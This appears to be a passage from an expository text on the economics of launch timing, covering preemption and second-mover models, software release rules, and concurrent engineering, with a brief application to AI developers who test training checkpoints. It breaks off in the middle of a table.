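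Suppose a firm sure of going first would adopt in year 5 and earn 10 million dollars, leaving 6 million for the follower. The other firm would do better by adopting just before year 5, which gives the first a reason to move earlier still. The date keeps moving earlier until adoption is so expensive that leading earns no more than following. One firm adopts then and the other adopts later, and competition to be first has eliminated the leader's extra profit.

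Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms may adopt late and together. With more than two firms, payoffs need not be equal. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, explain that with three firms, the fight to be second rather than third can bring the second adoption so far forward that no firm will pay the even higher cost of adopting alone before it. The first two firms then adopt at the same moment. Fear of coming last is therefore enough to produce a cluster that an observer might mistake for imitation or a response to good news about the technology.

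### Why a firm may prefer to go second

In *Better Late Than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1995) model a product whose quality rises at a constant rate after a breakthrough that both firms can use. Each firm enters the market once, with the quality available on that date, and sells that version from then on. While only one firm is in the market, it earns more the better its product is. Once both have entered, their profits depend only on the gap in quality between their products.

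The model is easiest to solve backwards, starting with the second firm's decision about how long to keep improving its product after the first firm enters. Another month of work widens the quality gap and raises the second firm's future profit, but postpones that profit. The firm should enter once further work would raise its profit, in percentage terms, no faster than the interest rate. Since only the gap matters, the best delay is the same whenever the first firm entered.

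The first firm can predict that delay, so every possible date of first entry has a known payoff for the leader, L, and for the follower, F. A later first entry lowers F because it pushes back the follower's whole schedule. L rises at first, because more work improves the leader's product, then falls once the loss from delay outweighs the gain in quality.

The outcome depends on whether L peaks before or after it reaches F. If L reaches F first, both firms want to lead as soon as leading pays as much as following, and one of them enters at that date, which is the preemption outcome again. If L peaks first, one firm enters at the peak, the same date it would choose if its rival could not enter before it. The rival has no reason to enter earlier, because following pays more.

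Dutta and colleagues call this second outcome a *maturation equilibrium*. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. The leader keeps the full profit from its time alone on the market, but the follower earns more overall, which economists call a *second-mover advantage*. The leader would rather be the follower but can't force its rival to enter first. If the firms are identical, there are two such equilibria, one with each firm in the lead, and the model doesn't determine which one occurs.

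In their worked example, buyers' tastes for quality are spread evenly from a low value a to a high value b, and the late entrant has the advantage only if tastes are diverse enough. By their formulas, a/b must be below about 0.03, meaning that the least interested buyer values quality at most about a thirtieth as much as the keenest. The example also assumes that everybody buys one of the two products once both are on sale, even people who barely care for either. It shows that firms can enter at different times with the later one earning more, but gives little reason to think this is common.

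### Where the late entrant's profit comes from

A market where people can also decline to buy is more realistic, and the arithmetic is still manageable. Suppose tastes spread evenly from 0 to 1, production costs nothing, and a buyer with taste θ will pay up to θ times a product's quality. A firm alone with quality q charges q/2, sells to the keener half of the buyers and earns q/4 a year. When a better product of quality Q is also on sale, the two firms' yearly profits follow from formulas in Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*:

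weaker product: qQ(Q − q)/(4Q − q)²

better product: 4Q²(Q − q)/(4Q − q)².

Suppose quality rises by 1/7 a year. A firm that enters in year 4 has quality 4/7 and earns a profit of 0.143 a year while it is alone in the market. In year 7 a rival enters with quality 1. The first firm has to cut its price from 0.29 to 0.07 and sells to only 29 percent of the buyers, so its profit falls to 0.021 a year. The rival charges 0.25, sells to 58 percent of the buyers and earns a profit of 0.146 a year.

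Without interest, the early firm has earned a total of 0.43 by year 7. The late firm then gains on it by 0.125 a year and catches up after another 3.4 years. The late firm therefore earns more overall if the market lasts past about year 10.4, or year 11.1 with interest at 5 percent.

*Would You Like to Enter First with a Low-Quality Good?* (Lambertini and Tedeschi, 2007) presents a two-period model with an equilibrium in which the first entrant sells the lower-quality product and earns more than the second. Therefore, when the first entrant chooses low quality and the second chooses high quality, either one can earn more.

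The example compares payoffs for fixed entry dates and does not solve for an equilibrium. If the market lasts 15 years and the first firm enters in year 4, the second firm should wait until about year 9. A first firm that expected this would reconsider its own entry date.

### Cheap research and costly research

When firms choose their own entry dates, the cost of research determines whether the second mover keeps its advantage. *Second-Mover Advantages in Dynamic Quality Competition* (Hoppe-Wewetzer and Lehmann-Grube, 2001) extan earlier model by Dutta and colleagues to include that cost. When improving quality is cheap, the firms race to be first and end with equal payoffs. When it is expensive, they play a waiting game in which the second entrant earns more, and its advantage grows steadily with the cost.

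This seems backwards, since the late entrant pays for research for longer. The example helps to explain it. In the table, both firms choose their entry dates in a market that lasts 15 years, with an interest rate of zero, and each pays a fixed amount for every year it spends on development.

| Development cost per year | First entry (year) | Second entry (year) | First entrant's total profit | Second entrant's total profit |
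|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 0.15 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 0.13 | 0.59 |

If research is free, a firm sure of entering first would keep improving its product until year 7.2. By then the product would be good enough to earn 1.06 over the life of the market, against 0.78 for the follower's. Both firms would rather lead, so competition between them brings the first entry forward to year 5.8.

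When research costs 0.10 a year, a leader prefers to stop paying for it much sooner and enters in year 3.6 with a poor product. The other firm gains more by continuing its research and facing a weak competitor than by entering first, so neither firm races. In this market, the racing stops once research costs about 0.05 a year. If the cost rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the first entrant bears nearly all of the loss, while the second entrant's profit is almost unchanged because facing a weaker rival makes up for the higher research cost.

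The lowest-quality products in the table come from markets where firms are not racing to lead. The first product has a quality of 0.83 when research is free and the firms compete to lead, but only 0.31 at the highest research cost, where each firm would rather follow. A poor early product is therefore weak evidence that competition rushed its maker, because the maker may have found further research too expensive.

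### Later tests of the result

*Innovation timing games*, by Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube (2005), compares waiting to improve a product with waiting to lower its production costs. They again found that a firm that enters late with a better product has the advantage only if research is costly. If waiting instead lowers the firm's production costs, the late entrant has the advantage however much research costs.

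Sun (2025), in *To Commit or Not to Commit in Product-Innovation Timing Games*, asks whether the result depends on firms being free to change their plans. In a numerical case where both firms fix their entry dates in advance, the follower enters almost four times as late as the leader and earns about six times as much. If only one firm can commit to a date, it commits to entering second, but earlier than it otherwise would. This threat makes the leader enter earlier too, so the committed firm competes against a lower-quality product.

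In *Preemption with a Second-Mover Advantage*, Smirnov and Wait (2020) found that firms may enter inefficiently early even when following pays more than leading at every date. A firm that would rather follow than lead today may still prefer leading today to waiting years for a rival to enter first. A rival that expects the firm to lead for this reason may enter even earlier, and in some cases one of them enters immediately. Smirnov and Wait connect this early entry with premature product launches in several markets.

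Uncertain demand affects the quality a firm chooses as well as when it enters. In Pawlina and Kort's *Strategic Quality Choice under Uncertainty*, the follower waits until demand is high, when investing in quality is more profitable, and its better product may drive the pioneer out. The threat of a follower tends to raise the pioneer's quality when demand is fairly predictable and to lower it when demand is very uncertain. Pawlina and Kort mention the Comet airliner, which lost out to the Boeing 707, and the spreadsheet VisiCalc, which lost out to Lotus 1-2-3. They call this evidence anecdotal, and it doesn't show how often pioneers lose, because both examples are pioneers that lost.

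Firms may also learn from each other. In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, the second entrant has a lower cost of entry because it can study the first one's successes and failures, and firms prefer to go second when demand is high. The paper cites evidence from oil and gas drilling that firms do benefit from waiting in this way. Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2022) combine such learning with the threat of competition and find that going first is better early in the game and going second is better later.

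### Old products and repeated launches

Dutta and colleagues found that a firm with an older product may have to launch a new one before a newcomer does, even though a launch by either firm would end the profits from the old product. If the newcomer were going to lead, it would do so earlier than the established firm would. Once that date passes without a launch, the established firm can conclude that the newcomer means to come second. Its best response is then to go first, although that role is less profitable. The newcomer leads only when the old product earns enough.

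The established firm may instead have an advantage in the new market, perhaps because it sells something similar and knows the customers. Dutta and colleagues found that such a firm always enters first when the market favours staggered entry. If its advantage is large enough, it also earns more than the follower.

Entering only once is a strong assumption for technology companies, which replace their products regularly. Riordan and Salant (1994) modeled two firms that can adopt a series of new technologies and compete fiercely on price. One firm adopts every new technology, and the race to stay ahead reduces the total value of its profits to zero. They note that this need not happen when competition is milder.

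Dutta and colleagues can also allow for products that improve after launch, as long as quality rises faster in the laboratory than on the market. If a firm could improve its product just as quickly after launch, for instance by updating software, it would gain no quality by delaying entry.

### When waiting earns nothing

The late entrant in the example earns more because buyers can see that its product is better. Suppose its three extra years of work go entirely into safety, which buyers can't judge. It then enters in year 7 with a product that looks no better than the early firm's, and since production costs nothing, price competition drives both firms' profits to zero from then on. The late entrant earns nothing, while the early firm keeps the 0.43 it earned when it was alone in the market.

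Lock-in reduces the reward for entering later with a better product, even when buyers can see its quality. Smirnov and Wait added a switching cost to their product example, so buyers who have used the first product need an extra benefit to change. The cost grows the longer they have used it, which gives each firm a stronger reason to enter first. As a result, the firms race and earn equal payoffs.

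The same effect appears in the comparison of years 4 and 7. A switching cost of 0.1, two-fifths of the late entrant's original price, lowers the late entrant's profit from 0.146 to 0.101 a year and raises the early firm's from 0.021 to 0.032. The late entrant then does better only if the market lasts beyond year 13.2, instead of year 10.4.

Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, can cancel a lead in quality. If the early product's existing users make it as attractive as one with 3/7 more quality, new buyers see the two products as equal, and the price war returns. If the network effect is stronger still, new buyers prefer the early product even though the later one is technically better. The second firm might wait even longer to restore the gap, but the first could keep gaining users in the meantime.

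If the prize is winner-take-all, the first entrant keeps the whole market and a follower earns nothing from a better product in year 7. The firms then return to the race for priority that Bobtcheff and colleagues describe.

A disaster caused by the first product can increase or destroy the reward for waiting, depending on which firms it affects. If it ruins only the firm responsible, the second entrant gets the market to itself and earns 0.25 a year with quality 1, instead of 0.146, so a patient firm should welcome the prospect of such a failure. If regulators ban the product or buyers abandon it, the market closes to everyone, and the patient firm loses most because nearly all of its income lies in the future.

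Suppose that in the 15-year market, with entries in years 4 and 7, the early product carries a constant hazard rate of a disaster that ends sales for both firms. The late entrant's advantage disappears at a hazard rate of about 0.17 a year. Above 0.21, the late entrant would expect to earn less than the early firm even if the market had no 15-year limit. It can't protect itself by taking more care with its own product, because the danger comes from one its rival has already launched.

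## When to stop testing software and release it

In the launch models so far, more work improves a product in ways that buyers notice. But software teams often spend the last part of a project finding faults, which buyers notice only when something breaks. Since the 1970s, engineers have fitted curves to the number of faults that testers find to judge when more testing is no longer worth its cost. These curves are called *reliability-growth models* because a program should fail less often as its makers remove faults.

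### Fewer faults every week

A widely used curve comes from Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*. Suppose a program starts with about a faults, and testers have the same hazard rate b of finding each of them. The number they can expect to have found by day t is

a(1 − e^(−bt)).

This uses the same math as the memoryless patent race, but applies it to many faults at once. The fault count on any single day is random, and only the average follows the curve.

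With 100 faults and a hazard rate of 0.05 a day, testers can expect to find 30 faults in the first week, then 21, 15 and 10 in the next three. The count falls even though they work just as hard, because fewer faults remain. The number remaining halves about every two weeks, so getting from 4 faults to 2 takes as long as getting from 40 to 20.

Okumoto and Goel added costs in 1980 and derived a release date. Ito, Dohi and colleagues (1999), in *The Software Release Games Revised*, set out the rule in its basic form. Let c₁ be the cost of a day's testing, c₂ the cost of removing a fault before release and c₃ the higher cost of removing it afterwards. Another day of testing costs c₁, and each fault it turns up saves c₃ − c₂. The firm should release on the day T when the two balance:

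ab·e^(−bT) = c₁/(c₃ − c₂).

The left side is the number of faults testers are finding per day, so a manager can compare it directly with the project's records.

Suppose that a fault costs $1,000 to fix before release and $11,000 afterwards, and that testing costs $10,000 a day. Testing pays for itself until testers find only one fault a day, which happens after 32 days. The firm then releases the program with 20 faults still in it, called *residual defects*. If all 20 eventually surface, testing and repairs cost $622,000 in total, compared with $1.1 million without any testing and about $750,000 with 60 days of testing.

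| Change to the example | Release (days) | Residual defects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 20 |
| 200 faults at the start | 46 | 20 |
| Testers find faults twice as fast | 23 | 10 |
| A fault after release costs the firm 101 | 78 | 2 |
| A day's delay costs 20 | 18 | 40 |
| A fault after release costs the firm 6 | 18 | 40 |
| A fault after release costs the firm 3 | 0 | 100 |

A program that starts with twice as many faults takes two more weeks to test, but the firm still releases it with 20 faults left. That number depends only on the costs and on how fast testers find each fault. It never reaches zero, however much a fault costs after release, because the last few take too long to find.

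### The same date for two different reasons

Suppose a rival is about to sell a similar program, and each day of delay now costs the firm another 10 in lost sales. A day's testing then costs 20, which is more than it saves once testers find fewer than two faults a day. The firm therefore releases after 18 days, with 40 residual defects. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) summarises 2012 work in which Jiang and colleagues also quantify how lost market opportunity leads to earlier release.

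If the firm has no rival but pays only 6 of the 11 that a fault costs after release, while customers or strangers bear the other 5, finding a fault early saves the firm 5 instead of 10. Testing then stops being worthwhile when it finds only two faults a day, so the firm releases after 18 days with 40 defects, as it did when it had a rival.

The two cases match because the rule depends only on the ratio of the cost of delay, c₁, to what the firm saves by catching a fault early, c₃ − c₂. Doubling the cost of delay has the same effect as halving that saving. Someone who knew only the release date and the number of defects could not tell whether competition had hurried the firm or the firm was ignoring harm to others.

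The harm to society can be the same too. In the second case, releasing two weeks sooner saves the firm about 39 and costs other people 100, a net loss of 61. In the first case the firm saves more, but mainly by keeping sales it would otherwise lose to its rival. If those sales merely move between the firms, the net loss is again 61.

What the firm does after its rival leaves the market could show which explanation is right. A firm that feared losing sales would go back to testing for 32 days, while a firm that bears only part of the harm from its faults would still release after 18. The remedy also depends on the explanation. Making the firm pay the full 11 for each fault would restore 32 days of testing in the second case but change nothing in the first, where the firm already pays it. A *common rule*, meaning a limit on speed or a testing duty that binds every competitor, could require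 32 days in both.

### When the rival also chooses a date

A fixed daily loss represents a rival crudely, because the rival also chooses when to release. In *Optimal software release policy based on a two-person game of timing*, Zeephongsekul and Chiera (1995) objected that existing release rules considered only costs, and instead modelled two competing producers.

In their game, a program's chance of success in the market is zero at the start, when it is full of faults. The chance rises to a peak with testing, then falls back to zero as the product becomes obsolete. The first firm to release either wins the market or fails, and the second can make a sale only if the first has failed. Each firm pays for its own testing and repairs.

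In equilibrium, neither firm's release date is predictable, because if one firm were sure to release on day 30, its rival could do better by releasing on day 29. Each firm instead plays a *mixed strategy*, drawing its date at random from a range, with odds that leave the other firm unable to gain by favouring any particular date. Managers don't choose dates by lottery, but a rival who can't predict their decision faces much the same uncertainty.

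In Ito and colleagues' solution of the basic game, neither firm releases later than it would alone. Each expects only the profit it would make by releasing first on the earliest date in the range.

The effect can be large. In a simple case that ignores costs, two identical firms each have a chance of success that peaks at 80 percent. A firm without a rival would wait for the peak. With a rival, it may release at any time after its chance reaches 38 percent, and half the time it releases before the chance reaches 49 percent. Its overall chance of winning the market falls from 80 percent to 38 percent.

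In the mathematics of duels, this game is called *silent* because neither firm learns whether the other has already released. (Zeephongsekul and Chiera called their game noisy, but Ito and colleagues point out that it is silent.) In a *noisy* game, each firm sees the other's release, so a firm whose rival has failed can keep testing until its own best date. With the numbers above, releasing first and releasing second are equally profitable once the chance of success reaches 44 percent. The reasoning in Fudenberg and Tirole's preemption model implies that the first release should come at that point. The first product still enters the market with little more than half of its maximum chance of success.

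Researchers have found faults in the general mathematics more than once. Ito and colleagues found that the 1995 procedure for calculating release dates doesn't always give a unique answer and sometimes gives none. Dohi, Teraoka and Osaki (2000), in *Software Release Games*, offered a method that they said overcame its "fatal problem". Saito and Dohi (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium Strategies Revisited in Software Release Games*, reported faults in both the original game and that revision, and showed that equilibria exist under certain conditions on the costs and other parameters.

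The games support the idea that rivalry brings release forward, but this result depends partly on the assumption that a successful first release takes the whole market. A later, better program can't win customers back, whereas in the model by Dutta and colleagues it can. The payoffs have the opposite effect, giving a firm more reason to test than a real firm would have, because a firm that loses the market still pays to fix the residual defects in a program nobody bought.

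### How well the curves predict real projects

The release rule depends on an accurate curve, which in turn rests on strong assumptions. The curve assumes that faults are independent and equally easy to find, and that testers find them at random and remove each one without creating another. The costs in the release rule also treat all faults as equally serious. Goel himself examined the assumptions and limits of such models in *Software Reliability Models* (1985), six years after the original paper.

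*Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council study of American defence systems, notes that repairs sometimes introduce new faults, so a program's reliability can fall as well as rise during development. If one repair in five added a new fault in the example, testers would have to find 100 faults instead of 80 to bring the number remaining down to 20, and release would be delayed from 32 days to 40.

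Developers may also still be writing code while others test it. Wood's *Software reliability growth models* (1997) compared the standard assumptions with practice at Tandem, a computer manufacturer, and found that this could raise the total number of defects during testing. If new code added one fault a day in the example, the number of hidden faults would fall towards 20 but never reach it. Testers would always find slightly more than one a day, so a firm following the rule would never stop testing.

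Some systems reach release without becoming more reliable. *Predicting Field Defects Based on Software Test Results* (2006) uses data on two products, the operating system OpenBSD and a telecommunications system, to illustrate another way to predict field defects when standard growth curves don't apply.

Faults aren't found independently when one hides others. If a program crashes at the login screen, testers can't find faults in the pages behind it until somebody fixes the crash. Some models therefore use an S-shaped curve, on which the rate of discovery first rises and then falls. With the same 100 faults and rate of 0.05, testers would find less than one fault a day for the first five days under such a model. A manager who mistook this for the low rate at the end of testing would release the program with nearly all of its faults.

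The assumption that all faults are equally easy to find matters most for forecasts of how many faults remain. We can compare the 100 faults in the example with those in a program that has 85 slightly easier ones, which testers find at a hazard rate of 0.06 a day, and 100 very obscure ones, which they find at a rate of 0.003 a day.

| Expected number of faults | 100 equal faults | 85 easy and 100 obscure faults |
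|---|---|---|
| Found in week 1 | 30 | 31 |
| Found in week 2 | 21 | 21 |
| Found in week 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Found in week 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Left after 32 days | 20 | 103 |
| Surfacing in the next year, with the same intensity of use | 20 | 73 |

One of these programs has five times as many residual defects as the other, but four weeks of test results could not distinguish them, because the difference between their weekly counts is smaller than the variation due to chance. The release rule gives almost the same date for both, which is reasonable because paying testers to find the obscure defects costs more than it saves. The rule depends only on the current rate of discovery, which the firm can observe. To estimate how many defects remain, the firm has to assume that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data.

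Some methods estimate the number of remaining faults more directly. In fault seeding, developers plant faults and count how many the testers find. If testers find 8 of 10 planted faults along with 80 real ones, the program probably began with about 100 real faults, so about 20 are still undiscovered. The estimate is sound only if planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, and the National Research Council warns that seeding can be biased.

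Forecasts of software reliability have a mixed record. Tandem's engineers predicted the defects left in released products reasonably well, but had to alter the data or the technique for each release. A curve that needs such adjustments is more useful for explaining a past project than for setting the next release date. The National Research Council concludes that growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development. It prefers models that use other measurements, such as how much of the code has recently changed and how complex it is. At Cisco, which makes network equipment, Rotella, Chulani and Goyal forecast reliability from the numbers of incoming, fixed and unresolved bugs. They report a consistently high correlation with the number of defects customers encountered per million hours of use.

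A firm can also decide when to release as testing proceeds. Under a rule by Ozekici and Catkan (1993), it sets a new limit on further testing after each failure, and releases if that time passes without another failure. The rule uses what testers have learned so far and allows for the possibility that a repair didn't work. But this rule and the earlier ones all treat release mainly as the end of testing. According to Jiang and colleagues, a firm that keeps testing after release may release earlier with more bugs and still have fewer failures over the product's life.

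### A rare fault with severe consequences

Test records give the least information about failures that are both rare and severe. Suppose the program in the example also has one fault that testers would encounter about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. The chance of finding it in 32 days of testing is 0.3 percent. At release, testers are finding one fault a day, and this fault adds only 0.0001 a day to that rate, so no curve fitted to the ordinary faults could reveal it.

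Customers may soon run into a fault that the test team would find only about once in 10,000 days of testing. The National Research Council explains that software doesn't wear out and that the same inputs produce the same result every time. Every copy of the program therefore contains the fault. If 10,000 customers each use the program as heavily as the test team did, one of them will run into the fault about once a day. Customers who use the program in ways the testers never tried may run into it more often.

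A clean test record is only limited evidence that software is reliable. After 1,000 test runs without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident only that the program fails in fewer than about 3 runs per 1,000, provided the tests resemble real use. The simplest reliability estimate that the National Research Council describes is based on the share of test runs that fail, so it would put the same program's reliability at 100 percent.

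The severity of a fault has little effect on when the firm should release the software if the firm can only respond with more of the same testing. Suppose the firm knew that the fault would cause $10 million in damage and that it would have to pay for all of it. Each extra day of testing would have a one in 10,000 chance of preventing that loss, so it would be worth about $1,000. The firm would delay release by only two days, and the fault would almost certainly still be there.

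For a model that represents safety as delay, the type of work done during the delay therefore matters as much as its length, because waiting lowers the risk of a severe failure only if people use the time to look for that failure. One way to make software more reliable, according to a Defense Acquisition University course cited by the National Research Council, is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part could fail and what would follow. If such an analysis led testers to the right part of the program, and they could then find the severe fault as easily as an ordinary one, the first day of that search would be worth 500 to the firm, fifty times its cost.

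## Overlapping design and testing

A firm that wants to launch sooner can start testing before the designers have finished, instead of cutting testing short. Engineers call this *concurrent engineering*, meaning that a later stage of a project begins with preliminary information from an earlier one. In the older "over the wall" approach, the designers finished their work before handing it to the people who would test or manufacture the product.

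An early start saves time if the preliminary information proves right. If the design changes, the later team has to redo the work it based on the old version. Engineers call this *rework*. *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* gives the example of a toolmaker who builds a mould exactly to specification and has to rebuild it when the product's design changes. Rework can take as much as 50 percent of a company's engineering capacity, according to *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering* (Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer, 2002).

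### How much to overlap

In *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997) looked for the conditions under which overlap helps, whereas the common advice had been to overlap as much as possible. They applied their framework to the development of pagers and car doors.

*Communication and Uncertainty in Concurrent Engineering* (Loch and Terwiesch, 1998) summarises the two properties on which the framework depends. *Evolution* is how quickly the earlier stage's information settles. The designers of a car door may at first know only a range for the depth of its handle, which narrows as they work. *Sensitivity* is how long the later stage takes to absorb a change. A toolmaker who has only drawn the tool for pressing the door can adjust to a new handle quickly, but one who has already cut the steel cannot.

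Overlap works best with fast evolution and low sensitivity, because the early information is nearly final and mistakes are easy to correct. It works worst with slow evolution and high sensitivity. In that case, according to *Optimizing Overlap between Testing and Design in Engineering Product Development Processes* (Tahera, Eckert and Earl, 2013), designers using the framework should split up the information and see whether some of it settles early enough to pass on. They can also freeze the design before everything is settled, which spares the later team rework but makes the product worse than it could have been.

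Take an invented project in which design takes 10 weeks and testing takes 6, so that one after the other they take 16. Suppose that overlapping them by w weeks saves w weeks and adds 0.1w² weeks of rework. The project then takes

16 − w + 0.1w².

The best overlap is 5 weeks, which saves 5 weeks but adds 2.5 weeks of rework, for a total of 13.5 weeks. If the same overlap causes twice as much rework, the best overlap is 2.5 weeks and the total is 14.75 weeks. A firm that misjudged the rework and kept the 5-week overlap would take 16 weeks, as long as if it had waited for the finished design.

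Rework grows with the square of the overlap because when testing starts earlier, the testers face more design changes and have done more work by the time each one arrives. Suppose the designers make one change a week, and each change adds 0.2 weeks, or one working day, of rework for every week of testing already done. During a 5-week overlap, the testers face five changes, on average after 2.5 weeks of testing, so each change adds an average of half a week of rework.

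Loch and Terwiesch use the same reasoning but let the timing of the changes vary. The table applies their formulas to the invented project, leaving out the effort of communication. The designers make ten changes in each case. "Mostly early" means that the rate falls steadily from two a week to zero over the ten weeks of design, and "mostly late" means the reverse.

| Design changes | Best overlap (weeks) | Total time (weeks) |
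|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 5.0 | 13.50 |
| Evenly spread, each twice as costly | 2.5 | 14.75 |
| Mostly early | 6.0 | 11.44 |
| Mostly late | 2.9 | 14.62 |

The firm can run all six weeks of testing alongside the design and lose only a week and a half to rework if most changes come early. If most come late, the project takes almost as long as it would if every change required twice as much rework.

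Terwiesch and Loch (1999), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities*, looked for this pattern in 140 completed projects from several electronics industries around the world. They found that overlap reduced the time to completion more in projects that could resolve uncertainty early. Tahera and colleagues report that the study also found that testing seemed to slow the projects that resolved uncertainty quickly, perhaps because the tests had little left to reveal.

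The result fits the theory, but organisations that settle their designs early may be better run in other ways. Because the measure is completion time, a project that finished quickly by leaving faults in the product would count as a success.

### Telling the testers what has changed

Testers can respond to a change only once they know about it, and the longer they work on the old design, the more they have to redo. Stopping for every small change also takes time, since people have to meet, and perhaps recompile software or take a tool out of a machine. Loch and Terwiesch show that the designers should save up changes and pass them on when the number waiting reaches about

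√(2τμ/k).

Here μ is the number of changes a week, k is the time a change adds for each week of testing already done, and τ is the time lost at each stop. In the invented project, μ is 1 and k is 0.2. If each stop takes two working days, or 0.4 weeks, the designers should pass on changes in pairs. Each week of overlap then loses 0.2 weeks to stops and 0.1 weeks to the delay in passing on changes. The best overlap falls from 5 weeks to 3.5, and the project takes 14.8 weeks instead of 13.5.

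A firm that sets its overlap and its meetings separately will therefore miss the best combination. A firm that improves in small steps may miss it too. In one of Loch and Terwiesch's examples, two ten-week tasks overlap and most changes come late. Full overlap is fastest, but a team that adjusts gradually can get stuck at half overlap, because slightly more or slightly less would make the project slower.

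The two teams can also meet before the work begins to agree on proven technologies and approved parts, so that fewer changes arise later. In a version of the model where changes arrive at a steady rate, the firm does best either to prepare thoroughly and overlap the stages fully, or to skip the preparation and work largely in sequence. A survey of 120 projects in healthcare and telecommunications, reported in *Cooperative Planning, Uncertainty, and Managerial Control in Concurrent Design*, supports the broader claim that joint planning between stages reduces rework.

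### When nobody does the rework

Loch and Terwiesch assume in their model that teams keep working until the product meets a required standard, so too much overlap makes a project late but never makes the product worse. They defend this assumption by pointing out that slower carmakers' products were not appreciably better. The assumption is the one to worry about for safety, because a firm with a deadline can launch without doing the rework.

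Suppose the firm in the invented project has promised to launch after 11 weeks. With a 5-week overlap, the designers and testers finish their first pass by then, but 2.5 weeks of rework remain. If the firm launches anyway, it relies on test results that five design changes have made out of date, and any faults that the skipped tests would have caught become residual defects. A firm that never intended to do the rework would see no drawback to overlapping, so it would overlap by the full six weeks and launch after ten, with six such changes.

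Firms also unintentionally miss work that needs redoing. In *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome*, Ford and Sterman (2003) simulated a project in which imperfect checks let some errors pass from stage to stage and reach the customer. They based the simulation on a real chip project that was due to take 39 weeks but took 69. Making the stages overlap 50 percent more shortened the simulated project by 22 percent, and a further increase of the same size shortened it by only another 6 percent.

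The first increase also reduced the total work, counting repeats, from 1.55 to 1.27 times the project's planned scope. But the errors left in the product at release rose from 5 percent of the project's scope to 6.7 percent, which a manager watching only the schedule and the workload would have missed.

That rise comes partly from an assumption, since Ford and Sterman made checks less effective as overlap increases. They did so because of what engineers had told them. At one large manufacturer, staff said that they put early prototype parts into later prototypes to keep up. They also postponed failure mode and effects analysis or did it less thoroughly. A team that saves time this way gives up one of the few methods that can find a rare, severe fault before release. (The simulated errors are broader than safety faults, and include missing features and designs that are hard to manufacture.)

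Engineers may also find an error and say nothing. *The Liar's Club* (2003), a companion paper, takes its name from the weekly meetings of team leaders at a large defence contractor. Each leader hid that their part of the project was behind schedule, hoping someone else would confess first and force a delay. Anyone who admitted a problem risked being blamed for holding up the whole project.

In the simulation, complete concealment in the stages before the final test raised the errors released to customers from about 1 percent of the project's scope to 6.8 percent. Adding 50 percent more overlap raised them further, to 9.8 percent, but with honest reporting the same increase raised them only to 1.4 percent. Concealment also delayed the project by 15 weeks, because the final test exposed many of the hidden errors after other teams had built on them. Complete concealment is an extreme case, since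 Ford and Sterman estimated that staff on the real chip project had concealed about half of the rework they knew of.

An outside deadline, such as a rival's expected launch, could therefore lower quality even if senior managers want every fault fixed, because they would see a project on schedule and have no reason to postpone the launch.

### Testing a version that nobody will use

Overlap can weaken the tests, even when everyone does the work and reports it honestly. Tahera and colleagues interviewed six engineers at a British maker of diesel engines, which tests each new engine in three phases and redesigns it between them. Physical tests take so long that the company often starts, and sometimes finishes, a redesign before the previous phase's results are in. A durability test may run almost to its end before anything breaks, and the failure may then force a change of material. The framework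 advises against overlap when evolution is slow and sensitivity is high, as it is here, but the company sees no other way to meet its delivery dates.

Parts can also arrive late. If a new piston hasn't come from the supplier, the company may run the engine test with a prototype piston, or simulate the engine on a computer. Tahera and colleagues give the example of a substitute test that reduces the risk by 30 percent instead of the planned 50. The company can't sign off the engine on that basis and has to test it again with the real piston, but the substitute test is still useful because it can reveal faults early.

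Tahera and colleagues propose running purpose-built computer simulations alongside the physical tests, so that designers get usable predictions sooner. Engineers would have to check each simulation against physical results before relying on it, which is easier for a modified engine than for an entirely new one.

AI developers face a similar problem. They save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, during training and can test one while training continues. But further training can change the whole model, whereas a new piston changes one part of an engine. Training meant to make the model better at writing code may also change how it responds to a dangerous request. Results from a checkpoint apply to the released model only if later training didn't change the relevant behaviour, and a developer can't confirm that without testing the released model.

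Suppose a set of tests would find half of the serious faults in the released model. If the developer runs them on an earlier checkpoint instead, and 40 percent of those faults arise in later training, the tests find only 30 percent. Later training may also remove a dangerous behaviour that the checkpoint showed, in which case the tests make the released model look worse than it is.

Sensitivity varies from test to test. An automated test takes little work to repeat, so a developer can easily run it on every checkpoint and again on the final model. A test that takes outside experts several weeks is much harder to repeat, so a developer facing a deadline has the strongest reason to reuse the checkpoint's results for tests of this kind. If a race model measures safety by weeks of testing, a developer that does this scores the same as one that spent as many weeks testing the model it released.

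## When faster development comes with better quality

A firm that cuts tests short, or runs them alongside the design work, gets its product to market sooner at some risk to the product. Yet in many surveys, the firms that develop products fastest also do best. Both can be true, because the surveys compare different firms, while the trade-off concerns what a single firm gives up when it hurries. The surveys therefore don't show that there is no trade-off, as some managers conclude.

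### The speed–quality frontier

A firm's *speed–quality frontier* is the best quality it can reach for each development time, given its methods and staff. Many firms fall short of it. If engineers lose two weeks waiting for a committee to meet, the firm can abolish the committee and launch the same product two weeks earlier. Once the firm has removed this kind of waste, a shorter schedule means a worse product. Better methods, such as automated tests that run overnight, move the whole frontier, so the firm can develop faster, make a better product, or do some of both.

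Suppose that after t months of work a product reaches a share 1 − e^(−t/τ) of its full quality, where a smaller τ means better methods. Three firms have τ values of 12, 6 and 3 months respectively. A rival could launch first and take the whole market, with a constant hazard rate, so each firm follows the stopping rule from Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, with interest ignored. The table gives their launch dates and quality at two hazard rates.

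| Firm's methods | Rival's hazard rate 5% a month | Rival's hazard rate 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
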